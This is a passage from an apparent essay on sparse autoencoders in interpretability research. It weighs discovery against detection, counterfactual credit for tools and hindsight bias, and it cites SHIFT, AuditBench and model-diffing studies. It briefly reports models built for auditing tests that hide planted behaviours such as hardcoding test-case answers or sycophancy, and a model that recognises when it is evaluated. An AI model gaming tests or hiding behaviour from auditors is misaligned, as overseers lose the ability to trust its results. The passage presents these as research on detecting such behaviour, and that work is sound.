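Nanda said the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had failed at several other practical tasks, and researchers had found more and more technical problems, including missing features and features that fail to fire when they should. The few successes seemed niche and contrived, or involved discovery. Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some of them should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole. He counts a probe as a non-interpretability baseline when its user only wants the classification and never examines the direction it learned. When such a baseline beats an SAE, he concludes that interpretability is less necessary for that task than people had thought.

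Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the post, largely agreed with Marks and said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general. He still thought SAEs were underperforming for the effort the field had put into them.

### Concepts as inputs and outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have failed at tasks where the user supplies the concept and succeeded at tasks where the method has to find it. A user who wants to detect mentions of dogs, or make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, already knows the concept. Explaining why some headlines get more clicks is different because the user has only the headlines and click counts, and needs the method to find concepts that explain the difference.

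Their main example of success is earlier work by Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses of the form "headlines that mention X get more clicks".

Peng and colleagues offer two reasons why a method could be poor at detecting known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones. The first is that practically unlimited concepts might explain the clicks. A probe or a prompt can check any one of them, but only after someone has proposed it. An SAE provides a list short enough to search and varied enough to be likely to contain something relevant.

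The second reason is that an SAE's mistakes matter less in discovery. Once the SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the SAE. Even if the feature missed half of the relevant headlines, the new labels will include them. In a detection task, those misses would lower the score.

This is a good argument about false suggestions, but it doesn't cover missing ones. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, or several features each capture only part of it and none predicts clicks well, the researchers may never think to check that concept, even if they confirm every hypothesis on their list.

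### Do the examples fit?

The evidence is less tidy than the division suggests. The table adds two cases that fall on the wrong side of it.

| Task | What the user supplies | Result against baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts in 113 datasets | Concept and labelled texts | SAE lost |
| Steering towards a concept | Concept | SAE lost to prompting and fine-tuning |
| Stopping a model from writing regular expressions | Concept and a few labels | SAE won |
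| Finding accidental patterns in a dataset | Labelled texts | Simpler methods did similarly well |
| Finding what predicts clicks on headlines | Headlines and click counts | SAE won, according to Peng and colleagues |
| Explaining how a model plans a rhyme | A prompt | Peng and colleagues mention no comparison |

The regular-expression result from Karvonen and colleagues is a success with a known concept. Peng and colleagues list such exceptions themselves, including the filtered steering results from Arad and colleagues. They also say SAEs may turn out to be useful for known concepts, so this result does little to weaken their position.

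The accidental patterns are a bigger problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features could expose flaws in datasets, much as the question-mark feature did for DeepMind. One feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as well as the official labels did, because so many of the labels were wrong. The researchers started with a labelled dataset and learned something about it that they hadn't specified, which is what Peng and colleagues mean by discovery. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE, by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages where it responded most strongly. Peng and colleagues describe this study's classification tasks in some detail but don't discuss its discovery results.

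Smith and colleagues give the SAE a little more credit. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read the data by hand, though they think other methods could have found such patterns with more time. Still, a probe can evidently help with discovery if someone reads what it responds to. The division into known and unknown concepts therefore describes the user's goal better than it describes what each tool can do.

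The rhyming example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the SAE. A model wrote a line ending in "grab it" and then one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the model and confirmed that it was planning ahead. This is an interesting discovery, but once someone suspects that a model plans its rhymes, they can name the candidate words and train probes for them.

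The same study's addition example fits the distinction better. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature represented a units digit of 5 and another represented adding a number near 40 to one near 50. Together they produced 95. A researcher would be unlikely to list that pair of concepts beforehand.

Peng and colleagues also cite SAEs that found differences between two versions of a language model, unexpected preferences in human ratings of chatbot answers, and properties of proteins. They don't say how another discovery method would have done on any of these. They do report a comparison for the headlines, where the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model and topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share. So the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery rests on that one comparison, and the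 same five people wrote both the headline study and the position paper.

Peng and colleagues reply to the objections that the most important problems involve known concepts and that their division between known and unknown concepts is too strict. They don't address the possibility that a method using less compute would discover just as much, which had come up a year earlier in the discussion of DeepMind's post.

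The participant who raised it sees SAEs as ordinary unsupervised learning, like clustering. Such methods are useful for a first look at a model or dataset, but they leave odd gaps and often draw boundaries where the user wouldn't. Once the user has a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably do better. On this view, we should expect SAEs to lose to probes, just as we would expect a clustering algorithm to lose to a classifier trained on labels. But SAEs then have to compete with other ways of generating hypotheses.

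Tom McGrath, in the same exchange on X, was more enthusiastic about unsupervised learning and called it "the only way to actually learn something new". Even if he is right, SAEs are only one of many unsupervised methods.

### Known concepts that nobody can label

Marks roughly estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and he suspects that Nanda would put the figure near 100%. He thinks most of the value comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data can isolate the part that worries you.

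He gives the example of a model that answers questions for a human. It might report what it believes is correct, or what it thinks the human believes. The two strategies produce the same output when the human is right, and when the human and the model share a mistake. The difference is easy to state, but if people can't supply labeled examples where the outputs differ, they can't train a probe to tell the strategies apart.

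The forum post *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* distinguishes a hard version of this problem, with no classification data from the relevant cases, from a relaxed version, with inputs but no labels. The problem is close to the concerns of Marks's team at Anthropic. According to *Samuel Marks*, a profile page from the research training programme MATS, the team wants to judge AI systems by whether their reasoning looks suspicious and not only by their outputs.

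None of the main known-concept tests covered this situation. Kantamneni and colleagues sometimes provided very few or unreliable labels, but they always provided some. In AxBench, a language model could write labelled examples for less than a cent per concept. The situation also doesn't fit the other side of Peng and colleagues' division, discovering unknown concepts, because the user knows exactly what to look for.

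Marks and his co-authors had tried a version of it with a method called SHIFT. They started with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, but partly by using gender. A person read the descriptions of the features the classifier relied on, picked out those related to gender and switched them off. This removed the unwanted cue without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Marks knew of only one other technique that could work under those conditions, a type of model built from the start around named concepts.

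Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that the task was easier than he had expected, and he became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder ones. He maintains that the conceptual argument holds, because deleting words won't help when the unwanted cue isn't tied to particular words. That seems right, but he still has no demonstration in which SHIFT beats a simple baseline. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because anyone prepared to put serious effort into interpretability could use that effort to create the missing data instead.

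### What DeepMind's team did next

In late 2025 the team turned its approach to SAEs into a policy for all of its work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Researchers are supposed to start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when these fail.

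In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being evaluated. Simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. The steering acted on a known concept, so Peng and Marks could both accept this result without changing their minds. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

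Not everyone has adopted the pragmatic approach. Barez and colleagues treat it and the ambitious approach as two of six current research orientations. One open problem they list is whether proxies measure what they are meant to. In the dispute over SAEs, for example, people who agreed about the scores on harmful requests still disagreed about what those scores measured.

Under a rule that favours proxy tasks and simple baselines, a discovery task could serve just as well as one with a known concept, provided that somebody could define and measure success. Nanda had already told Marks that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in hypothesis generation and discovery, and that he leaned towards making these the field's central focus. He was particularly interested in tasks that involved debugging or understanding a model. He also agreed that the choice of tasks could have been much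 better, and asked for suggestions.

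## What counts as discovering an unknown concept?

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues explain that a concept is unknown when the researcher can't name it as the answer to their question, even if they understand the concept itself. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. Whether a concept is unknown therefore depends on the person and the time, and a colleague may already know the answer.

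Another of their footnotes fits badly with this. In it, Peng and colleagues discuss concept bottleneck models, which make each prediction by first scoring a list of named concepts. Experts originally wrote the list, and a language model writes it in newer versions, but Peng and colleagues say that the expert or the language model has to know the concepts beforehand. Suppose, though, that a researcher asks a language model for 1,000 concepts that might explain clicks, has it label every headline for each one, and tests which labels predict clicks. This researcher couldn't have named the answer before the test either, so a guess that succeeds is a discovery by the definition in the other footnote.

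Such a list is an obvious alternative to an SAE, because every guess on it can be given an ordinary supervised test. But testing 1,000 guesses on 500 headlines takes 500,000 labels, and even if none of the guesses is any good, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. An SAE also produces false positives, because its dictionary is a long list too. But an SAE learns its list from data, while a language model's list consists of guesses about what might matter.

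### Four kinds of unknown

Sometimes the concept is familiar but nobody suspects that it is relevant. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Movva and colleagues, who applied SAEs to the human ratings of chatbot answers that developers use to train chatbots. Raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A supervised method could easily have found the preference for toxicity, because almost any list of concepts to test would include it. Labelling the answers and counting how often the toxic ones won would reveal the direction of the effect even if researchers had guessed it backwards. Sustainability is less obvious and might only appear on a long list.

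In other cases, somebody has asked a question but doesn't know the answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, asked what had changed between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They gave both versions 1,000 prompts from real users and searched the answers for systematic differences, once with an SAE and once with a language model that read the answers. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that table use rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Someone listing guesses would also have put "uses more tables" near the top. This kind of unknown overlaps with the previous one, since the answer to a question can be a familiar concept that nobody suspected.

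It is harder to find something when nobody has thought to look for it. In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens of two language models by the similarity of the vectors that represent them, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. The same few tokens kept appearing near the centres of groups that otherwise made sense, and were also among the closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary. These tokens caused what the paper calls a previously undocumented failure mode in GPT-2 and GPT-3. One response reliably insulted Watkins, and many of the tokens made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting where they should always be the same.

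A simple program could have tried all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, but nobody had a reason to write it. A language model could have listed the failure only if it had generated the hypothesis that single tokens might cause one. Rumbelow and Watkins found the failure through k-means clustering, a decades-old algorithm, not an SAE.

Researchers can try to cover questions nobody has thought to ask by posing a very general one, such as what might be wrong with a model, and writing many guesses. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this in *AuditBench*. They trained models to conceal a behaviour and had an AI agent look for it. Some agents could read the results of Petri, a tool that turns written instructions into test conversations, which was run with 106 standard instructions. These agents found the behaviour in 30.9% of runs, against 35.5% for agents that could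 only chat with the model. They did much better on a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17) and much worse on one with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 against 60). Sheshadri and colleagues partly blame the instructions, which mostly describe high-stakes sabotage. A broader list might do better, but it would still be limited to what its writers thought of.

Finally, there may be no word for the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. One of their main examples comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose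 with lines it had considered and rejected, then looked for a direction v in its activations that satisfies

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at step t of a chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v. The direction must score every chosen position at least as high as the matching rejected one, while using as few nonzero entries as possible.

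Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could account for them about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only 12 to 16 puzzles per player, so the smallest gain amounts to one puzzle. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

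This method was supervised, but the labels came from AlphaZero's choices, so nobody had to name a concept. Finding these concepts from a list of guesses in English would have been much harder. Still, Schut and colleagues describe one of them in ordinary chess terms, as a plan that improves the player's piece placement while restricting the opponent's pieces. They also suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. If so, some of these apparently nameless concepts are combinations of familiar ones that humans had not thought to apply there.

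Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because they can describe any concept at greater length. They grant that this may be true, but say it would be cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time you mention one. A list of guesses could therefore contain the right description, but it probably wouldn't, because there are so many possible paragraph-long descriptions.

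A feature that matches no label in a database may still represent a concept people already know. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a language model that processes protein sequences, and fewer than 20% of the features matched a concept in Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. One of the unmatched features detects a shape that has no annotation in the database but that biologists call a hexapeptide beta helix. A familiar name can also make a new concept look like a known one. Researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and Hewitt and colleagues think the familiar name makes it easy to forget that the model's concept probably differs from ours.

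### From a feature to a finding

To produce a discovery, a tool has to represent the concept, rank it high enough for somebody to see, and describe it correctly. A person or an AI agent then has to notice that the concept matters, and somebody has to verify it. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of the concepts would be discovered.

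The protein study gives a rough idea of how much can be lost at the start. Simon and Zou checked their features against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, and at most 143 had a feature that matched well, compared with 15 for the original neurons. The protein model is small and may lack some of the other 290 concepts, in which case no SAE could have found them there.

An SAE's dictionary can contain a concept that goes unnoticed because it is ranked too low. The SAE method that Kempf and colleagues tested selects the features whose firing rates differ most between two models' answers, which favours common differences over important ones. Another of their experiments used a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of new prompts, but on those it always identified the right model. A trivial hypothesis that applies to every prompt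 and identifies the right model 51.7% of the time would get the same score if the score were the percentage of all prompts where a hypothesis is right minus the percentage where it is wrong. Both would score 3.4 percentage points. Kempf and colleagues criticise earlier work for using a score with this weakness.

The same experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which step failed. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model's, and only the language model that read the answers reported the difference. Perhaps no SAE feature represented the length of a whole answer, since SAE features respond to individual tokens. Or perhaps one did, but it ranked too low or got a misleading description.

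Some of the SAE method's descriptions are accurate but unhelpful. The language model wrote that the new Gemini "uses tables", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. For the model with the bad financial advice, the SAE method found more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. A hurried reader might mistake this for a change in grammar.

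A description can even produce the intended behaviour in a model while meaning nothing to a person. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new words by training it on examples of a concept, changing only the new word's vector. They then asked the model what each word meant and tested whether putting its explanation into a prompt produced the same behaviour. Some explanations contained words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader but had a similar effect on the model. Someone looking for new concepts would probably have dismissed those explanations.

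An agent can fail to notice a concept even when the description is good. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The agent saw SAE features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agents read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy.

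Verifying a discovery requires evidence from another source. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on one particular amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and they found the motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. They could confirm it quickly because somebody had already recorded it, so it was new only to users of Swiss-Prot. Another feature suggested where certain proteins bind two other molecules, but Simon and Zou say that this needs further work to validate. A finding that is new to everyone will usually take more work to check.

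### Cases that strain the definition

Researchers often give a discovery tool an outcome to explain, and a concept selected this way may not seem unknown. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges would jail. The mug shots alone accounted for up to half of the variation that the algorithm could predict. They then had people compare images that the algorithm rated differently and say what had changed. The answers pointed to how well-groomed and how heavy-faced the defendant looked.

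The algorithm learned from labelled decisions, but none of the labels mentioned grooming, so the concept was unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense even though the method was supervised. Ludwig and Mullainathan set a stricter standard. They report that demographics and existing psychology research don't explain their hypotheses, and that neither ordinary people nor experts already knew them, even tacitly. Choosing the outcome limits the search to concepts that predict it. At this stage, the researchers have discovered that grooming predicts jailing, which doesn't establish that judges respond to it.

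A planted behaviour poses a different problem because the organiser knows the answer. It can still count as unknown if that means unknown to the investigator, who can't name the behaviour in advance. But the investigator knows there is something to find, so the question has already been asked. The organiser also has to be able to describe a behaviour to plant it, at least with the methods Sheshadri and colleagues used. Finding a planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a tool can answer questions nobody has asked or find concepts nobody can name.

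The scoring can also reject real discoveries. In AuditBench, the agent makes ten predictions, and a language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that agents may instead report problems that the original model already had. Kempf and colleagues had a similar result with a version of Gemma 2 trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both of their methods missed this but correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. Nobody had specified that change beforehand, so it meets the definition of a discovery even though it was the wrong answer to the test.

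The Gemma experiment also raises the problem of a concept that a model uses but its outputs don't show. Kempf and colleagues reread the answers and found that none of them put the assumption about gender into words. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal it. The SAE didn't help because it was applied to a separate language model that processed the finished answers, so it had no access to Gemma's activations. Kempf and colleagues think a method with that access could plausibly have found the assumption.

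It would still count as an unknown concept, but it would be harder to verify. Prompts that give the model a reason to guess the user's gender might bring it out. If no prompt did, the only evidence would be in the activations, which can contain information that the model never uses. Schut and colleagues faced this problem with AlphaZero. They strengthened the directions for known chess themes in its activations, and it solved more puzzles on those themes. Such an experiment can show that a concept is able to influence a model's choices. If strengthening the concept changed nothing, there would be little reason to say that the model uses it.

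## When does a tool deserve credit for a discovery?

Researchers can verify a finding thoroughly and still not know whether they needed the tool that led them to it. An SAE feature drew the DeepMind team's attention to the question marks in its dataset, but someone reading a few dozen prompts might have noticed them just as quickly. Nobody observed what would have happened without the SAE, so people usually guess afterwards whether they would have made the discovery anyway. Psychologists have found that people tend to answer such questions poorly.

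### Judging with the answer in hand

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff had students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

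Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this. In every one, students who had read the reported outcome rated it likelier, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose. If the same holds for research, the most unexpected discoveries lose the most surprise once people know about them.

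The students also rated the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.28 for those who didn't know the outcome and 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkas had won.

Asking people to ignore what they knew hardly helped. Fischhoff told another group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates of its probability were still 9.2 points too high. When students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome would answer, knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

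Later evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper, with 890 participants, and two failures. A 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to this question because its participants judged the results of experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 participants but found a smaller effect. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people set the outcome aside. When the instructions changed from hindsight to foresight, their average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, about as much as the bias usually adds. The bias is probably real, but it seems to add about ten percentage points, and people can sometimes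 correct for it.

Hindsight could lead people to give a tool too little credit or too much. A reviewer who reads that the AI-written texts in a dataset tend to end in a full stop may think that anyone would have checked. The researcher who found this through an SAE feature may credit the feature and forget other hints that pointed the same way. Fischhoff's experiments measured only the first kind of error, but people in them also gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending they knew, which suggests the second. He compares explaining an event backwards from its outcome to solving a maze from the exit, where one doesn't see the places one could have got lost.

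The history of science gives another reason to doubt that a discovery depended on the method that produced it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton's argument is about people and doesn't transfer directly to tools. Several astronomers observed sunspots independently around 1611, so none of them was indispensable, but they all had telescopes. Even the telescope wasn't necessary, because Chinese astronomers had recorded large sunspots with the naked eye many centuries earlier.

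### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual credit puts a number on this. For a given finding, budget B and time T,

credit = P(finding | tool, B, T) − P(finding | no tool, B, T)

The second term is the chance that equally skilled people with the same money and time would make the same discovery using the best other method available to them.

Suppose many teams each spend ten hours looking for a flaw in a dataset, and 80% find it with an SAE while 60% find it without one. The SAE deserves credit for the 20-point difference, which can't be measured by counting only the SAE teams' successes. If the SAE never causes a team to miss the flaw when it would otherwise have found it, six of every eight teams that succeed with the SAE would have succeeded without it.

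The answer also depends on the deadline. If each team's chance of success per hour is constant, the same two rates give the following results.

| Hours of searching | With the SAE | Without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 17% | 11 points |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 40 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 2 points |

After 40 hours nearly every team has found the flaw, so the SAE has mainly saved time. Half of the teams with an SAE succeed within 4.3 hours, compared with 7.6 hours for teams without one. This fits Merton's view that most discoveries happen eventually and a tool can change only when they happen. Finding the flaw earlier can still matter a great deal if the model is about to go on sale.

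Unequal time limits can inflate the credit. Suppose the SAE teams spend four of their ten hours setting up the SAE, and the evaluator gives the other teams only six hours. The other teams' success rate drops to 42%, and the SAE's apparent credit nearly doubles, to 38 points. It is less clear whether to count the compute used to train the SAE. The amount is large, but training happens only once, and many people can use the result. Smith and colleagues point out that a user can check a dataset with a small model that already has an SAE, such as Gemma 2, before training anything on a larger model without one.

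Small experiments can't measure credit well. With 20 teams in each group, success rates of 80% and 60% mean 16 and 12 successes. The standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so a measured credit of 20 points would be compatible with no credit.

Credit also depends on what the other teams are allowed to use. If a second tool also gets teams to 80%, the SAE gets 20 points of credit compared with teams that have neither tool, but none compared with teams that have the second one. The second tool likewise gets no credit compared with teams that have the SAE, so either tool is useful but a team doesn't need both.

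### Flaws in datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues' work on faulty datasets is the clearest example of an SAE deserving less credit than it first seemed to. In CoLA, whose grammar labels are unreliable, a single SAE feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences that were labeled "grammatical" but made the feature fire, and found that many were ungrammatical. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. Human judges in the original validation of CoLA had disagreed with 13%, so the language models may have made some of the errors themselves.

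In another dataset, the task was to tell ChatGPT's text from human text. A feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Punctuation had no obvious connection with authorship, so the researchers looked at how the texts ended. AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts in a space. A probe trained on such data could score well without learning anything about writing.

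Kantamneni and colleagues made both findings with SAE features, then tried an ordinary logistic regression probe on each. The CoLA probe also flagged many mislabelled sentences. The other probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, responded most strongly to punctuation.

Kantamneni and colleagues have shown that the flaw can be found without an SAE, but not that finding it this way is nearly as likely as finding it with one. They already knew about the full stops when they read the probe's strongest responses. Somebody who didn't know might have taken a list of punctuation marks for noise and moved on.

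They think the SAE might still have two advantages. Websites such as Neuronpedia already describe features, so using the SAE is quicker in practice. A probe also combines everything it uses into one direction, so reading the examples it responds to most strongly tends to reveal only the most important cue, while an SAE can list several cues separately. If punctuation had been only the third-best cue in a dataset, the probe might not have revealed it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

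One advantage in the CoLA result didn't disappear. On the sentences that language models considered mislabelled, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, and both beat logistic regression by a considerable margin. All three were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The probes had probably learned some of the errors in the labels, which a single feature has little room to do. The feature is therefore more useful for detecting bad labels, but it doesn't judge grammar more accurately overall.

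Smith and colleagues already knew the flaws in their data when they guessed which ones they would have found without SAEs. The students in Fischhoff's experiments were bad at judging what they would have known without being told the answer.

Their comparison gives the SAE too little credit in one respect. They used the SAE to help clean the training data, so any benefit the ordinary probe got from the cleaning counted towards the baseline. They could have measured this benefit by also training the ordinary probe on the uncleaned data and comparing the two probes' scores on unfamiliar jailbreaks. If the score had been much lower without the cleaning, the SAE would have deserved some credit for the baseline's 0.999. To find out how much, they could have trained a third probe on data that someone had cleaned for the same number of hours without an SAE.

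### SHIFT and the deleted words

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in both professions. With Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the classifier got 61.9% right overall but only 24.4% in the worst of the four groups of profession and gender, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

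The researchers then identified the 67 SAE features that most affected the classifier's accuracy. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession and switched them off. Finally, they retrained the classifier's last layer on the same biased data. They compared SHIFT with several alternatives, including removing random features and an adaptation of the concept bottleneck method, but not with simply deleting gendered words.

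The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* makes that comparison by training an ordinary probe on the biographies after removing pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no correction | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
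| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Unbiased training data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Deleting the words matches SHIFT only if the probe reads layer 1. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, SHIFT with retraining is about 7 points better. SHIFT is meant for people who have no unbiased labels, so they couldn't find out by testing that layer 1 works better. It is unclear from the post how well word deletion would score if someone had to choose the layer without those labels. But deleting words takes so little effort that its success at any layer makes the original result less impressive.

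The post also suggests why deleting words works. Ten of the 55 features came from the stage where the model has looked up each token but hasn't yet processed the sentence. Removing those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly as good as removing all 55. If SHIFT mostly removes words, it might fail on the same tasks where deleting words fails. But removing only the other 45 features raised accuracy in the worst group from 24.4% to 58.5%, so SHIFT did more than remove words.

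Marks and colleagues also claim that SHIFT works without anyone knowing beforehand what the unwanted cue is. That would be an advantage over deleting gendered words, which only someone who already suspects gender can do. But the experiment didn't test this claim, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem when they saw features for women's names and pronouns. Marks says he isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering this kind of cue, and that the impressive part is removing it once someone knows about it.

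### Two readings of a strong baseline

When a simple method turns out to match an SAE, Marks thinks people should conclude that the task was easier than it looked, so the SAE's success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs work. They should also conclude that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than they thought, which makes the whole field less important.

How much weight each reading deserves depends on the baseline. In an auditing game that Marks helped run, searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. He counts this almost entirely against the need for interpretability, because it showed that people can understand training data without looking inside the model more easily than he had realised. With the probes that exposed the punctuation cue, someone had to look at what the probe responded to, which is arguably interpretability too.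 So he thinks that result mostly moves credit from SAEs to other interpretability methods.

These readings correspond to different uses of the credit formula. If 95% of teams would find a flaw without help, even a poor tool will seem to work. That high rate may be specific to one flaw, or the rate may be high across the field, for nearly every flaw that anyone tries. A few examples can't show which is true, and researchers chose the examples above partly because they were easy to run. One participant in the same exchange accepts that methods without access to a model's activations can answer many questions about its behaviour today, but thinks this may not last. He sees that as a reason to keep working on interpretability and to try strong baselines every time.

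*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* similarly suggests two next tests. One is using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, because deception can't be identified from a short list of words. The other is finding the features that lead a reward model, which scores answers during training, to prefer flattery.

### How to measure credit

The easiest remedy for hindsight is for researchers to list the flaws or concepts they expect to find, and how likely they think each one is, before opening the SAE's results. Memory is not a reliable substitute for a written list. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to forecast events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their forecasts. They recalled giving higher probabilities than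 they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

A research team's own list is short, and a finding that isn't on it may still be obvious to others, so the team can also ask outside experts for forecasts. An expert who reads "the AI texts end in full stops" may call it quite likely, even if they probably wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The experts should first propose their own guesses, then rate the real finding mixed in with false ones, much as Fischhoff offered his students four outcomes. The team can use the guesses to estimate whether people would have thought of the finding, and the ratings to estimate whether they would have believed it.

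Neither method measures what people would find if they searched without the tool. To measure that, someone who doesn't know the finding has to search the same data for the same amount of time, and someone else has to judge the results. Kantamneni and colleagues could have come close by showing the examples the probe responded to most strongly to a colleague who hadn't seen the SAE features, and asking what was wrong with the dataset. AI agents make it practical to repeat such tests many times, but an agent may already know a published finding from its training data.

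Researchers also need to report searches that found nothing. If they publish only successes, the tool will seem to succeed every time. Kantamneni and colleagues generated descriptions of the best feature for each of their 113 datasets and examined the flaws of two in detail. We can't calculate a success rate from this because nobody knows how many of the other datasets have flaws that the features missed.

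Researchers applied few of these remedies to the dataset findings or SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a comparison without SAEs, but only after they knew the answers. Smith and colleagues relied on their own judgement of what they would have noticed. Marks and colleagues tested several alternatives to SHIFT, but knew what the unwanted cue was. Before Anthropic published its 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Stephen Casper recorded predictions about which tasks SAEs would perform, but not about what the features would reveal about the model.

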